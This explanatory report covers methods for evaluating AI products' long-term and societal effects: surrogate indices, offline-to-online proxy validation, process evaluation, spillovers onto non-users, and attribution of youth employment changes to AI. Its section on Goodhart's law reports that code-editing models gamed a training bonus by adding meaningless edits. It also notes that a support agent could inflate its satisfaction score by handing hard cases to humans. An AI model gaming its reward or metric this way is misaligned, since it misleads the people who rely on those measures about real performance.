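Surrogacy must hold for the early measures and students' background together. It fails if the new version makes students less willing to struggle with a long problem, because a ten-minute quiz doesn't test that willingness. It can also fail if something unrecorded, such as a parent's help, affects both quiz scores and exam marks. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) analyses this unobserved confounding and proposes a modified method for it.

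Long-term outcomes are also harder to predict from early measures when people keep using a product. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* points out that researchers have often used surrogates to study the long-term effects of short-term treatments, such as a job-training course that ends long before anyone measures its effect on a career. But an AI tutor is still giving hints in March, and a quiz that students took in October can't reflect the effects of those hints.

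The last assumption, comparability, is that people with the same early measures and background have the same expected outcome in both datasets. Suppose the older data come from 2021, when students answered online quizzes by themselves. If students can now paste the questions into a chatbot, a score of 80% indicates less knowledge than it used to. A new syllabus or a different country could also change how early measures relate to the outcome.

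These two datasets alone can't show that the assumptions are false, because neither contains the treatment, the early measures and the outcome for the same people. Athey and colleagues also prove that, without surrogacy, the data are consistent with a long-term effect of any size if the outcome has no upper or lower limit. The calculation still correctly estimates the treatment's effect on the index, but interpreting that estimate as an effect on June marks requires the other two assumptions.

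### A small gain that was really a loss

Suppose earlier records give the tutor's team this index, with every quantity in standard deviations:

predicted exam mark = 0.40 × unassisted quiz score + 0.10 × weekly sessions

The new version raises sessions by 0.5 and lowers quiz scores by 0.1. The predicted effect on exam marks is:

(0.10 × 0.5) + (0.40 × −0.1) = 0.05 − 0.04 = +0.01

The team keeps the new version because the predicted effect is positive. But suppose the new version also makes students worse at planning solutions to multi-step problems, which lowers their exam scores by 0.08 and affects neither early measure. The true effect is then 0.01 − 0.08 = −0.07, so the team has kept a harmful version.

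The predicted effect could have the wrong sign even without a hidden path. Keen students open the tutor more often and would do well without it, so part of the 0.10 weight on sessions probably reflects keenness. If an extra standard deviation of sessions adds only 0.05 to exam marks, the predicted effect becomes 0.025 − 0.04 = −0.015.

A larger experiment wouldn't reveal either error, but it would make the prediction look more certain. An index varies less than the outcome it predicts, so an effect of a given size is easier to detect on the index. If quiz scores and sessions are uncorrelated, this index has a variance of 0.40² + 0.10² = 0.17, compared with 1 for exam marks. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting an effect of 0.01 would take about 26,700 students per group with the index and 156,800 with the exam. The index requires fewer students because it excludes the variation in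 marks that the early measures don't explain, but the hidden loss would appear in that variation.

The team can still ask how large an unmeasured harm would have to be to change its decision. Here, any unmeasured harm above 0.01 would change it. A predicted gain of 0.15 would be much safer, because the harm would have to be fifteen times as large to cancel it.

### Predictions checked against what happened

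Athey and colleagues tested their method on a randomised trial of GAIN, a job programme for welfare recipients in California. Over nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate among participants in Riverside by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set that result aside, learned an index from 13,725 people in three other places, and applied it to the first six quarters of data from Riverside. The index predicted a gain of 6.1 points. If they had assumed that the average effect over those six quarters would last, they would have predicted a gain of 11.7 points.

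But with only one quarter of data, the index predicted a gain of 1.1 points. The six-quarter test was also easier than predicting an exam from a quiz, because the nine-year average includes the six quarters used in the index. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-term results across several studies. A library for tutoring would require several trials that measured both early behaviour and later learning.

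A commercial test in *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) had a similar result. After the first month, the index gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. Targeting based directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the existing approach.

The largest test on product experiments comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined 1,098 test versions of the company's personalisation algorithms. They used 14 days of data on a metric to predict its daily average over 63 days, and report that the prediction led to the same statistical conclusion as the full 63 days of data about 95% of the time.

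The 95% agreement rate makes the method look better than it is, because most changes had no significant effect. A rule that always predicted "no significant effect" would have agreed about 79% of the time. The 95% is also inconsistent with the paper's other figures. If about 79% of the 63-day results and 86.5% of the predictions were insignificant, the predictions and results must have disagreed in at least 7.5% of cases, which is more than the 5% that a 95% agreement rate implies.

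Comparing launch decisions is more informative. Of the changes Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79% also showed a significant gain after 63 days. They included 65% of the changes it would have launched based on the longer test, and none turned out to be significantly harmful. Netflix would need about 50% more experiments to find the same gains, but each would take two weeks instead of two months, which is worthwhile for a company with plenty of ideas to test.

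The tutor's team would be using its index for a much harder prediction than Netflix's. Netflix predicted a metric from earlier readings of the same metric, and the first 14 days count towards the 63-day average. The tutor's team wants to use sessions and a quiz to predict results on an exam eight months later.

Netflix has also used past experiments to choose among proxies. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) uses 123 earlier A/B tests to estimate how much different launch rules would have raised the long-term metric. The researchers chose tests similar to those they expected to run in the future. The new proxy did better than the old one, and Netflix later computed it for 257 tests.

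### When early and late effects point in opposite directions

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought that effects rarely change sign between the short and long run. They also agreed that it is often hard to find a better predictor of a long-term metric than its own early value.

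The exceptions they listed include changes to content quality, which matters for AI products. Facebook weakened the quality rules in its ranking system for a random group of users. Weakening the rules against clickbait and pages full of adverts had the biggest impact. After a month these users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active. In another experiment, Facebook sent people only relevant notifications. Time spent on the site fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group. Similarly, if an AI tutor stopped giving away answers, students might use it less in October but more by June.

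Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence on such reversals is scarce. Long experiments are expensive, and companies tend to stop the ones with very large early effects, good or bad. The experiments that continue may therefore be those in which early and late results are most alike.

The participants generally preferred to learn the link between early and late measures from past experiments, because ordinary usage data don't separate a product's effect from the habits of its heaviest users. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music-streaming service Pandora, methods using observational data often misestimated the long-term effect and sometimes got its sign wrong.

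Learning the link from experiments alone requires at least as many long-running experiments as there are measures in the index. Small experiments can also make a link appear where none exists. If the treatment group happens to include a larger share of keen students, its October quiz scores and June marks will both be higher. Across many such experiments, the estimated effects on quiz scores and marks will tend to rise and fall together, even if no version of the tutor changed anything.

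### From offline AI scores to A/B results

The easiest early measure to collect is a Level 1 score, because the team can compute it before any user sees the new version. Several companies published tests of such scores in 2026, but the outcomes they used were engagement, satisfaction or other business measures. None of these studies connects a change in an offline AI score to a later change in health, learning or income, and very little other work does.

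In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026), Li, Nath and colleagues at Meta scored versions of an AI assistant on 4,832 stored examples. A classifier estimated how likely each reply was to bring the user back within six hours. A formula then combined that score with other information about the versions to predict the change in engagement over seven days. The researchers fixed the formula before checking it against 113 comparisons from eight new experiments.

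| | Classifier score alone | Full formula |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted a clear change | 72 | 75 |
| A/B test found a significant change in that direction | 24 | 58 |
| A/B test found a significant change in the opposite direction | 31 | 0 |

All 31 reversals occurred when the two versions used models from different capability tiers. The formula corrected them with a term indicating which model was in the higher tier. Among the 78 comparisons between models in the same tier, the formula predicted 25 correctly and the classifier 23, too small a difference to establish an improvement. Li and colleagues use the formula to choose which versions to test first and still rely on A/B tests for launch decisions.

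*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports a strong correlation between scores in simulated conversations and online results for customer-support agents at Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million users. For questions about card delivery, the new agent raised the share of customers who got help without a human by 29 percentage points compared with earlier versions. A correlation can also be useful before a product exists. In *A/B Agent* (2026), a language model's overall scores for proposed business strategies had a correlation of 0.67 with the strategies' A/B test results, though the model was scoring plans rather than an AI product's replies.

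*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), from Spotify, examines how strong the link between offline scores and online outcomes must be before a team can skip the A/B test. The relevant evidence is a collection of past changes, each with its effects on the offline score and the online outcome. A measure can satisfy Prentice's criterion within every experiment and still be useless for this purpose, for instance if a higher score goes with better outcomes for some kinds of change and worse outcomes for others.

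Schultzberg uses such a collection to set a rule for whether to launch a change, drop it or run an A/B test. A team launches a change without a test only if, given its score, the probability that it has no benefit or does harm is below a chosen limit. In an invented example, the offline effects explain 60% of the variation in the online effects, and the team accepts a 10% risk. It could launch any change that raised the score by at least 2.94 points and drop any that lowered it by at least 3.02. That would settle only 20% of changes, and the rest would need an A/B test.

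Using a language model to grade the replies can add error. In Schultzberg's example, a new version raises the true share of good replies by 2 points, to 65%, but the grading model is 3 points less likely to rate a good reply as good when it comes from the new version. The measured score therefore falls by 0.25 points, and testing more replies would only make the team more confident in the wrong result.

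Schultzberg also tried the rule on 183 headline changes from Upworthy, a media site that tested its headlines on readers. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. The effects on these ratings explained about 2% of the variation in the effects on clicks, even after correction for sampling noise. The rule would have launched a headline only if its rating rose by 134 points, which is impossible on a scale of 0 to 100, so it sent every change to an A/B test. Clarity and clicks are different goals, which probably explains much of the result. A team that scores an AI tutor for accuracy but wants students to learn may have the same problem.

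### IDinsight's cycle

The tutor's team could get better evidence about its early measures by running an impact evaluation first and relying on proxies afterwards. That is the order in IDinsight's cycle, which has four steps:

1. Let the product stabilise. Check that the model and product work and that users' knowledge, attitudes or behaviour have begun to change.
2. Run an impact evaluation against a group without the product, and collect the candidate proxies at the same time.
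3. Improve the product through A/B tests, using the final outcome where possible and proxies from the impact evaluation where it isn't.
4. Run a new impact evaluation once the context, the product or users' behaviour has changed enough to put the old result in doubt.

For the tutor, the context would change if schools improved their maths teaching or students without the tutor started using free chatbots. The product would change if the team added science lessons. Users' behaviour would change if the novelty wore off, or if students learned to pass the quizzes without understanding the mathematics. IDinsight gives no numerical threshold for "enough", so the team should decide in advance which changes would trigger a new evaluation, or it will be tempted to keep quoting a favourable old result.

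The second step provides a dataset with the treatment, the early measures and the outcome for the same students, which the surrogate index lacks. The team can then compare students with similar quiz scores, sessions and background, and check whether June marks still differ between those with and without the tutor. If they do, either the tutor affects marks in ways the early measures don't capture, or something unrecorded is distorting the comparison. Athey and colleagues ran this kind of check on the GAIN data. With data from three or fewer quarters, being in the programme still clearly predicted later employment, so the early measures were not yet a surrogate.

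Passing this check provides only limited validation of the proxy, because one impact evaluation measures just one effect on the proxy and one on the outcome, for one version of the tutor. The next version may work differently. For example, a quiz that captures the effect of better hints may miss the effect of a new voice feature that distracts students.

Errors can also build up between evaluations. Suppose the first evaluation finds that the tutor raises marks by 0.20 standard deviations, and the team then makes five updates, each with a predicted gain of 0.03. The predicted total effect is 0.35. If each update also lowers marks by 0.05 in ways the proxies miss, the true effect is only 0.10. IDinsight recognises that adding gains relies on strong assumptions, which become less plausible over time.

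The four-level sequence that Abrol and colleagues proposed has the advantage of delaying an expensive trial until a product has shown promise. But a team that follows it strictly chooses its proxies before it has any trial results to check them against. The team can borrow an index from school records or another product's trial, but comparability then becomes a greater concern. IDinsight's cycle also begins with checks on the model, the product and its users, and in practice differs mainly in what it adds after the first trial.

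The cycle seems better for an AI tutor, because exam results arrive within a year and the team will probably make many changes afterwards. It is less suitable for a product whose benefit takes ten years to appear, or one that a small nonprofit may abandon next month. IDinsight's *Governing AI takeaways from the 2026 AI for Good Global Summit* reports that teams building AI products have come to rely on frequent, "directional" signals because their systems keep changing. The cycle lets those teams check whether the signals correctly predict if outcomes will improve or worsen.

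### Goodhart's law

A proxy that passes every check can still fail because a team makes it a target. People call this Goodhart's law and usually summarise it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Weekly sessions may at first rise mainly when students find the practice useful. Once a product manager has to raise them, the team will look for anything that works, including reminders, daily streaks and easier questions. Sessions then go up, but they no longer predict learning as they did before.

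In a workshop example given by Sigerson and colleagues, a company finds that people active on day 7 also tend to be active on day 60, so it sends everyone a notification every seven days. The notification raises activity on day 7, but that increase does little to predict who will still be active on day 60.

GitHub had a similar problem while training a model to suggest code edits. To encourage suggestions that changed several places at once, it added a bonus for them to the training reward, but some models learned to add meaningless edits, such as trivial comments. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compares nine candidate models trained with the bonus and nine trained without it. The median number of edits was 1.41 with the bonus and 1.33 without it, but the median acceptance rate on a benchmark built from users' past reactions was 30.7% with the bonus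 and 34.4% without it. GitHub removed the bonus, though it may not explain the whole gap because the groups also differed in other ways.

A team can also raise its score on a proxy by changing who counts towards it. Gupta and colleagues point out that a support agent's satisfaction score will usually rise if it passes difficult cases and frustrated customers to human staff. The agent hasn't become better at helping people, so Nubank also tracks how many customers the agent serves without a human.

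Using several measures makes this kind of improvement harder, but a team that optimises an index will tend to work on whichever part is easiest to raise. In the tutor's index, raising sessions by one standard deviation increases the index as much as raising quiz scores by a quarter of a standard deviation. A reminder may increase sessions by that much in a week, while raising quiz scores requires better teaching.

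Some disappointment would occur even if nobody targeted the wrong thing. Suppose a team tests ten versions that have no effect, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05. On average, the best of the ten will appear to gain about 0.08 by chance. Testing the winner again on new students removes this error, but it doesn't show whether the proxy still predicts the exam.

That requires the team to keep measuring the outcome after it starts trusting the proxy. Schultzberg warns that once teams start launching changes based on a score, they usually stop running experiments on those changes, so they can't see the relationship between the score and the outcome weaken. Teams can avoid this by picking some approved changes at random and testing them fully anyway. The tutor's team might do this with one approved version in five, leaving a random group of students on the previous version until the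 June exam.

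## Effects on people and institutions beyond the user

A team that measures June exam results learns only about the students who take the exam. The homework tutor may also change how those students' teachers plan lessons and, if enough schools adopt it, how much a university can learn about an applicant from an exam grade.

Measuring only a product's users can miss its effects on three groups. The first is the people the user serves, such as the patients of a nurse who consults an AI tool. The second is the user's colleagues and other services. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, for example, colleagues took longer to review code when AI agents helped write it. The third is society as a whole, because a product can change prices, competition for jobs, how institutions work, or shared information. For example, if AI-written reviews fill a shopping site, customers who have never used AI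 lose a source of advice.

### When the hospital is full

IDinsight gives the example of an AI tool that helps midwives in rural clinics screen for high-risk pregnancies. The tool is meant to identify women at risk so that midwives refer more of them to hospital and more of them survive. This can fail even if midwives do their part perfectly, because a woman may have no transport or may find the hospital full.

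Suppose a district has 1,000 pregnant women, 100 of them at high risk. Without the tool, midwives refer 40 women, of whom 30 are at high risk, and the hospital has room for all 40. The tool flags 80 of the 100 high-risk women but also 90 of the other 900. Midwives refer all 170, but the hospital still has room for only 40. If it admits women in the order they arrive, about 19 of the 40 will be at high risk (40 × 80/170), compared with 30 before.

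Measures of the midwives' behavior would look excellent because they use the tool for every patient, follow its advice, and refer more than twice as many high-risk women as before. Yet fewer high-risk women get treatment. Whether the tool helps or harms depends on hospital staff, who never use it. If they instead assessed everyone on arrival and admitted the most urgent cases, they could fill all 40 places with high-risk women, and the tool would do some good.

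Teachers can similarly influence whether an AI tutor improves learning. IDinsight points out that the tutor may displace other learning activities, and that teachers may put less effort into a topic they believe the app has taken over. Some programmes ask teachers to coach students while the AI delivers most of the curriculum, and some teachers may struggle with the change from lecturing. For these reasons, students could use the tutor as planned and learn no more than before.

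### Process evaluation

To find such problems, IDinsight recommends process evaluation, which compares how a program was carried out with how it was supposed to be. Evaluators extend the theory of change beyond the user to everyone who influences the outcome, and write down what each person must do differently. For the midwife tool, these people would include ambulance drivers, hospital doctors and the midwives' supervisors. Evaluators then use records, surveys, interviews and observation to examine the weakest links. IDinsight suggests four checks, shown here with invented examples of problems.

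| Check | Question | Problem it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | Does the tool fit existing routines and culture? | Midwives have to enter every result twice, in the tool and in the clinic's register |
| Feasibility | Do clinics have the resources to use it? | The clinic has no electricity on two afternoons a week |
| Fidelity | Do people deliver the programme as intended? | Midwives fill in the screening form after the woman has gone home |
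| Sustainability | Can it continue with less outside support? | Referrals stop when the nonprofit no longer pays for transport |

These methods come largely from public health. Oral rehydration therapy, a cheap solution of salt and sugar for people with diarrhoea, spread slowly even though it worked. Clinicians preferred intravenous drips, mothers wanted to stop the diarrhoea rather than replace the lost fluid, and distribution was poor. The therapy succeeded once programmes trained mothers and community health workers to prepare it themselves. Improving the formula wouldn't have solved these problems, just as a more accurate model wouldn't add beds to the midwives' hospital.

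A ministry can easily measure fidelity badly, for example by counting completed screening forms because that number is available every month. In its account of the 2026 AI for Good summit, IDinsight warns that checking whether people followed a procedure, instead of what they achieved, can hide failures. It recommends looking for places where people hesitate, correct the software by hand, invent workarounds or quietly stop using it. If midwives complete every form but keep a handwritten list of the women they are really worried about, an evaluator will learn more from the list than from the completion rate.

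A process evaluation checks whether the programme is running well enough for a trial to test it fairly. It does not estimate what would have happened without the tool, so it can't show that the tool helps more women survive. The four levels, as the Center for Global Development worded them in April 2026, don't include a separate level for process evaluation.

### Whether delivery must work before a trial

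IDinsight would explicitly require satisfactory implementation before a Level 4 trial starts. Otherwise a funder may pay for an expensive trial, find no effect, and conclude that the AI doesn't work when the problem was that the ambulances didn't arrive.

However, the places that meet this condition may be unusual. Suppose four of a country's ten districts pass the checks, and in a trial there, the tool raises the share of high-risk women who get hospital treatment by 10 percentage points. If it would raise that share by only 1 point in the other six, the average gain across all ten would be 4.6 points ((4 × 10 + 6 × 1)/10). A minister who bought the tool for the whole country because of the trial would get less than half the expected benefit.

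A trial in well-prepared districts shows whether the tool can work, while a trial in typical districts shows what would happen if the government bought it now. A finding of no effect in typical districts would be correct and useful, even if the tool works elsewhere. A sensible compromise is to require teams to fix the faults they could fix everywhere, such as poor training or double data entry, but to keep districts with bad roads or crowded hospitals in the trial if the programme will eventually operate there. Teams should also publish how many districts failed the checks and why. If they provided extra transport or coaching to help a district pass, buyers have to count that support as part of the product and its cost.

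### One hundred applicants for ten jobs

A well-delivered product can still affect people outside the programme. Suppose 100 people apply for 10 jobs, and evaluators randomly choose 50 of them to receive an AI application writer. Those 50 win 7 jobs (14%) and the others win 3 (6%), so the trial shows a gain of 8 percentage points. If all 100 receive the tool, employers still fill 10 jobs, and the average applicant has the same 10% chance as before the tool existed. Multiplying the trial's gain by 100 applicants would wrongly predict eight more people in work.

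The trial correctly estimated the advantage of having the tool when half of the applicants have it. However, the comparison group's results don't show what would have happened if nobody had it. Each half would then have won 5 jobs on average, so the tool's users gained 2 jobs and the others lost 2. The 8-point difference therefore consists of a 4-point gain and a 4-point loss.

The table shows what happens at other levels of use, assuming that an applicant with the tool is always 7/3 times as likely to get a job as one without it.

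| Applicants with the tool | Chance with it | Chance without it | Difference | Jobs filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10% | – | 10 |
| 10 | 20.6% | 8.8% | 11.8 points | 10 |
| 50 | 14% | 6% | 8 points | 10 |
| 90 | 10.6% | 4.5% | 6.1 points | 10 |
| 100 | 10% | – | – | 10 |

An ordinary trial would show a benefit whenever some applicants had the tool and others did not, so repeating or enlarging it wouldn't reveal the problem. Usage data wouldn't reveal it either, because each applicant has a good reason to use the tool when anyone without it does worse. If the tool costs £5, all 100 applicants could sensibly pay for it, spending £500 in total to end up where they started.

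This result depends on the number of jobs staying fixed. If employers have vacancies they can't fill, clearer applications might lead to more hiring. The tool could also help suitable people explain their skills, so that the same 10 jobs go to people who do them better. But if it makes every letter equally polished, employers could lose a way to tell applicants apart. A funder may also care who gets the jobs. Giving the tool only to people who write in a second language might be worthwhile even if total employment stays the same.

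Many benefits don't involve competition. One student can learn fractions without making it harder for another to learn them, although a student who gets a place at a selective university takes it from someone else. People also compete for beds in the midwives' hospital, as they do for the jobs. If half the clinics had the screening tool, their patients might take beds from patients at the other clinics, and a trial comparing the two groups would count that loss as part of the tool's benefit.

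### Randomising the share of users

Trials often randomise whole villages or clinics to limit contamination between groups. To measure effects on non-users, evaluators can randomise twice. In a trial of an AI tool that writes job applications, for example, they would first randomly assign each town to have none, half or all of its jobseekers receive the tool. In the towns assigned to half, they would then choose the recipients by lottery.

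In the thought experiment, 10% of jobseekers would find work in the towns without the tool. In towns where half of jobseekers have the tool, 14% of those with it and 6% of those without it would find work. The difference between these two groups is the same 8-point gain as in the ordinary trial. The harm to non-users is 4 points, because 6% of them would find work compared with 10% of jobseekers in towns without the tool. The average across all jobseekers is 10% in every kind of town, so the total effect is zero.

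The main drawback is the number of towns needed. Suppose the share of jobseekers who find work varies between towns with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and evaluators want to detect a 1-point change in the town average. That change is a third of a standard deviation, so the usual formula (15.68/d²) gives about 141 towns per group. A nonprofit that works in five towns can't run this trial. The design also fails if towns aren't separate job markets, for example because their residents compete for the same remote jobs, or if everyone can already use an equally good free chatbot.

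### Observing a whole society

When evaluators can't keep some places free of a product, they have to study its effects without controlling who uses it. This is often the case in the systemic layer of Weidinger and colleagues' framework.

Administrative data are records that organisations keep for other purposes, such as payrolls, hospital admissions and exam results. They include people who don't use AI and often begin before a product existed, so researchers can look for earlier trends. But a payroll record rarely shows whether an employee or manager used AI, let alone which product.

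Repeated surveys can include direct questions about AI. In early 2026, the Banque de France asked some 7,000 firms about AI in its existing monthly survey. Genre and Parpais report for the bank that two-thirds of firms with at least 20 employees said they used generative AI. Asking the same questions each year would show how use changes. Firms' own estimates of how AI has affected their productivity are weaker evidence, since the developers in METR's study misjudged even their own speed.

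Incident reports describe particular failures or harms. Like red-teaming, they can reveal a problem that nobody thought to measure, but not how common it is. If reports about a chatbot rise from 40 to 80 a month while its users also double, the number of reports per user hasn't changed. News coverage could also double the number of reports without any change in the chatbot.

In multi-site observation, researchers record the same things in several workplaces, such as who checks the AI's work and how long the checking takes. They can then see whether a tool that saves one employee an hour adds two hours to a colleague's work. Such studies are expensive, though, and organisations that agree to take part may be better run than those that refuse.

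### FRAME's plan

The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, aims to make evidence from different settings easier to combine. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, the white paper that FRAME released in March, distinguish three layers of evidence:

1. Abstract knowledge is about what a model can do in principle, and comes from benchmarks and similar tests.
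2. Contextual knowledge is about what happened in a particular setting, and comes from user research, audits, pilots and incident reports.
3. Systematic knowledge is about cumulative effects across many organisations, and comes from long-running field studies and monitoring at multiple sites.

They illustrate the layers with a study of generative AI in a workplace. From benchmark scores alone, managers might have expected AI to save employees time. Observation showed that employees handled more tasks at once, took on wider roles and worked more intensely. Systematic evidence would show whether this happens in most workplaces and who does the extra work. The layers concern how widely evidence applies, unlike the Playbook's levels. A randomised trial in one network of clinics would be Level 4 evidence, but would probably provide only contextual knowledge.

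FRAME plans to collect its evidence in a testing sandbox. Large panels of people will use commercial AI systems remotely for realistic tasks and report how they used, adapted or abandoned them. Scripted chatbot sessions will follow the same scenarios, so researchers can see what people do that the scripts miss. As in NIST's ARIA pilot, harmless tasks will stand in for dangerous ones. A metrics hub will then turn the records into six families of indicators, covering use, patterns such as rework and over-reliance, access for different groups, warning signs of harm, value to organisations, and long-term effects on culture and society.

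FRAME does not appear to have published any results. Schwartz and Waters report no trials and leave the exact formulas for the indicators to later work. In November 2026, the project's web page, Virginia State University's *FRAME*, described its aims and structure but listed no findings.

The sandbox seems better suited to studying users than society. A panellist who plays a transport dispatcher can report that the AI's routes needed correcting, but the test has no real passengers for those routes to affect. FRAME recreates workplaces so that organisations don't have to share private data, so the user's real colleagues and customers are also absent. Repeating the tests could show that panellists increasingly defer to AI, but showing that the products caused the change would require a comparison group. The third layer will therefore also need the field studies and multi-site monitoring that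 Schwartz and Waters describe.

### Young workers and the problem of attribution

Research on young workers shows how hard it is to attribute a social change to AI, even with very good data. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed US payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (1 − 89/110).

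The 19% is the gap between young people's employment in exposed and less exposed jobs, not the share who lost their jobs. It comes mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, but people who switch from exposed to less exposed jobs also widen it, because they shrink one group and enlarge the other. If each group started with 100 workers and 10 switched, the groups would have 90 and 110 workers, an 18% gap, although everyone still had a job. In the payroll sample, total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2%, but it grew in every older age group. Switching may therefore account for much of the gap, but probably not for all of young people's difficulties.

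Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, not causal, but they give several reasons to suspect that AI contributes to the gap. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms or control for remote work and exposure to interest-rate rises, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and experienced workers show no comparable gap. However, the gap shrinks when they control for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the payroll data.

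Responding to an earlier version that found a 16% decline, Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that the AI explanation is flawed. Remote work is another possible explanation. In *Is it AI or is it remote work that’s spiking youth unemployment?*, Dobson (2026) reports research suggesting that working from home makes employers less willing to hire young people. The two explanations are hard to separate because, according to Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026), jobs people can do remotely are also easier to automate.

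Evidence from France is mixed. Banque de France's *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post, reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. But it also reports that fewer contracts have ended, and that firms using AI intensively don't differ significantly from others in total employment. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. Employers have fewer posts to fill when fewer employees leave, so this doesn't mean there are 75,000 fewer jobs.

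AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* reports that in Sweden, employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by 6.5% in occupations exposed to AI relative to others. The researchers compared young people within the same employer, which removes the effect of a bad year for the whole firm. They attribute the overall decline in job advertisements mainly to a weaker economy.

Statistics Canada found less evidence that AI has reduced employment. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. The title of MoneySense's *Little evidence AI to blame for decline in youth hiring* states the conclusion of a later study by the agency. The Bank of Canada did find that unemployed people were having a relatively harder time finding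 work in highly exposed occupations than before, but its comparison starts in 2019, so some of the change may predate ChatGPT.

Together, these studies are fairly good evidence that young people in the United States, France and Sweden are finding it harder to enter exposed occupations. AI plausibly contributes, but its share is unknown. DG Trésor, part of the French finance ministry, similarly concluded in June 2026 that studies couldn't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time had passed and firms' adoption remained modest.

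Attributing part of the change to one product is harder still. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* explains that several prominent studies combine employment records with scores for each occupation's exposure to AI. In the US study, one set of scores is based on how susceptible an occupation's tasks are to language models, and another is based on the tasks people use Claude for. Neither shows which AI product, if any, an employer bought. Even if AI had caused the entire 19% gap, researchers couldn't use these scores to divide it among Claude, ChatGPT and their competitors.

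Brynjolfsson and colleagues identify several problems with comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't. Adopters may differ from other firms in ways that also affect hiring, and data on adoption are poor. Some employers may stop hiring because they expect to use AI later. Adopters may also grow by taking customers from other firms. The comparison would then count jobs that moved between firms as jobs that AI created, a problem similar to the one in the trial of the application writer.

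### Whether one developer should answer for the total

A developer can reasonably be held responsible for the wider consequences of its product because it chooses the price, features and marketing, profits from the product's use, and has usage data that outsiders lack. If every developer could avoid responsibility because it was only one of many contributors, nobody would be responsible for their combined effects.

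Suppose employers stop reading cover letters once AI writes more than 60% of them, and five companies' products each write 20%. If one company withdrew its product and its customers wrote their own letters, AI would still write 80%, and employers still wouldn't read them. An evaluation that measured only the effect of removing a single product would therefore find no harm from any of the five, even though together they caused employers to stop reading cover letters.

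The same example supports the opposite view. No single company could prevent the harm by withdrawing, and its customers would probably switch to the other four. Employment also depends on interest rates, laws and employers' decisions, which developers don't control. Requiring every developer to estimate its effect on the job market could stop a small nonprofit from releasing a useful product, while a large company could easily afford the study. Governments, unlike developers, can pay for retraining and have the democratic authority to decide whether cheaper services are worth fewer junior jobs.

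A developer should at least be responsible for effects that depend on its own launch. The midwife tool's developer can find out how many patients the district hospital can take, and should do so before sending 170 patients there. For effects that many products share, requiring usage data is more reasonable than requiring an estimate of each product's contribution. Anthropic already publishes data on the tasks people use Claude for, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues used to separate automating uses from complementary ones. If all the large developers published comparable figures by occupation and region, national statistics agencies could study the products' combined effect. The case for holding one developer responsible is much stronger if it supplies most of the market, because its decisions then largely determine the total effect.

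## Who does the work and how teams share evidence

Within a single project, different specialists usually collect the evidence at each level, so it can fail to reach the people who need it.

The Playbook gives each level to a different profession, according to the Center for Global Development:

| Level | Who leads | Who supports them |
|---|---|---|
| Model | AI and machine-learning engineers | Domain experts, product owners and user researchers, who help with the rubric, metrics, golden dataset and safety tests |
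| Product | Product managers | Data scientists, who construct metrics, design dashboards and analyse experiments |
| User | User researchers and behavioural scientists | Data scientists and AI engineers, who help with surveys, text analysis and the software for experiments |
| Impact | Economists, policy researchers and other social scientists, ideally working with outside evaluators | AI engineers, who keep the product stable and track its versions |

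These roles are "proficiencies rather than headcount", so one person can hold several and consultants can fill others. At a nonprofit with three staff, the developer might also run the A/B tests, and a former maths teacher might write the golden answers and interview students. But if the same person writes the rubric, tunes the system and grades the replies, nobody is likely to notice a mistake in the rubric.

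The brief lists domain experts only at the first level, but evaluating the tutor requires its maths teacher at all four. A teacher would know that use drops in March because of a school trip, that a quiz tests memory more than understanding, or that the June exam leaves out half of what the tutor covers.

### When each specialist has one number

Suppose the engineer changes the tutor's instructions to give fuller answers, and teachers' approval of its replies rises from 91% to 94%. A month later, the product manager sees that weekly sessions have doubled and credits a new reminder. The user researcher finds that students try fewer problems on their own and blames a hard chapter in the textbook. Each explanation is reasonable, but nobody has connected all three changes to the new instructions.

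Specialists can also disagree about a single reply. A researcher who works on voice software for cars told van der Maden and colleagues about sessions in which users think aloud. When the model did something only roughly related to a request, the technical staff saw a bug, but the user was delighted and felt it had done just what they wanted. Airbnb's *Eval-driven development* recommends that teams develop metrics together from failures they have observed, agree in advance on what must be true before a launch, and name one person to settle any remaining disagreements about what counts as good.

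Few teams seem to write such agreements down. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed nineteen practitioners. Thirteen described meetings or workshops to reach a shared understanding, but only six described documenting and sharing their evaluation practices. The paper also describes a related problem, in which a team has plenty of evaluation results but doesn't know what to fix because it can't tell whether the prompt, the retrieval step or the model caused a failure.

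### Joining the records

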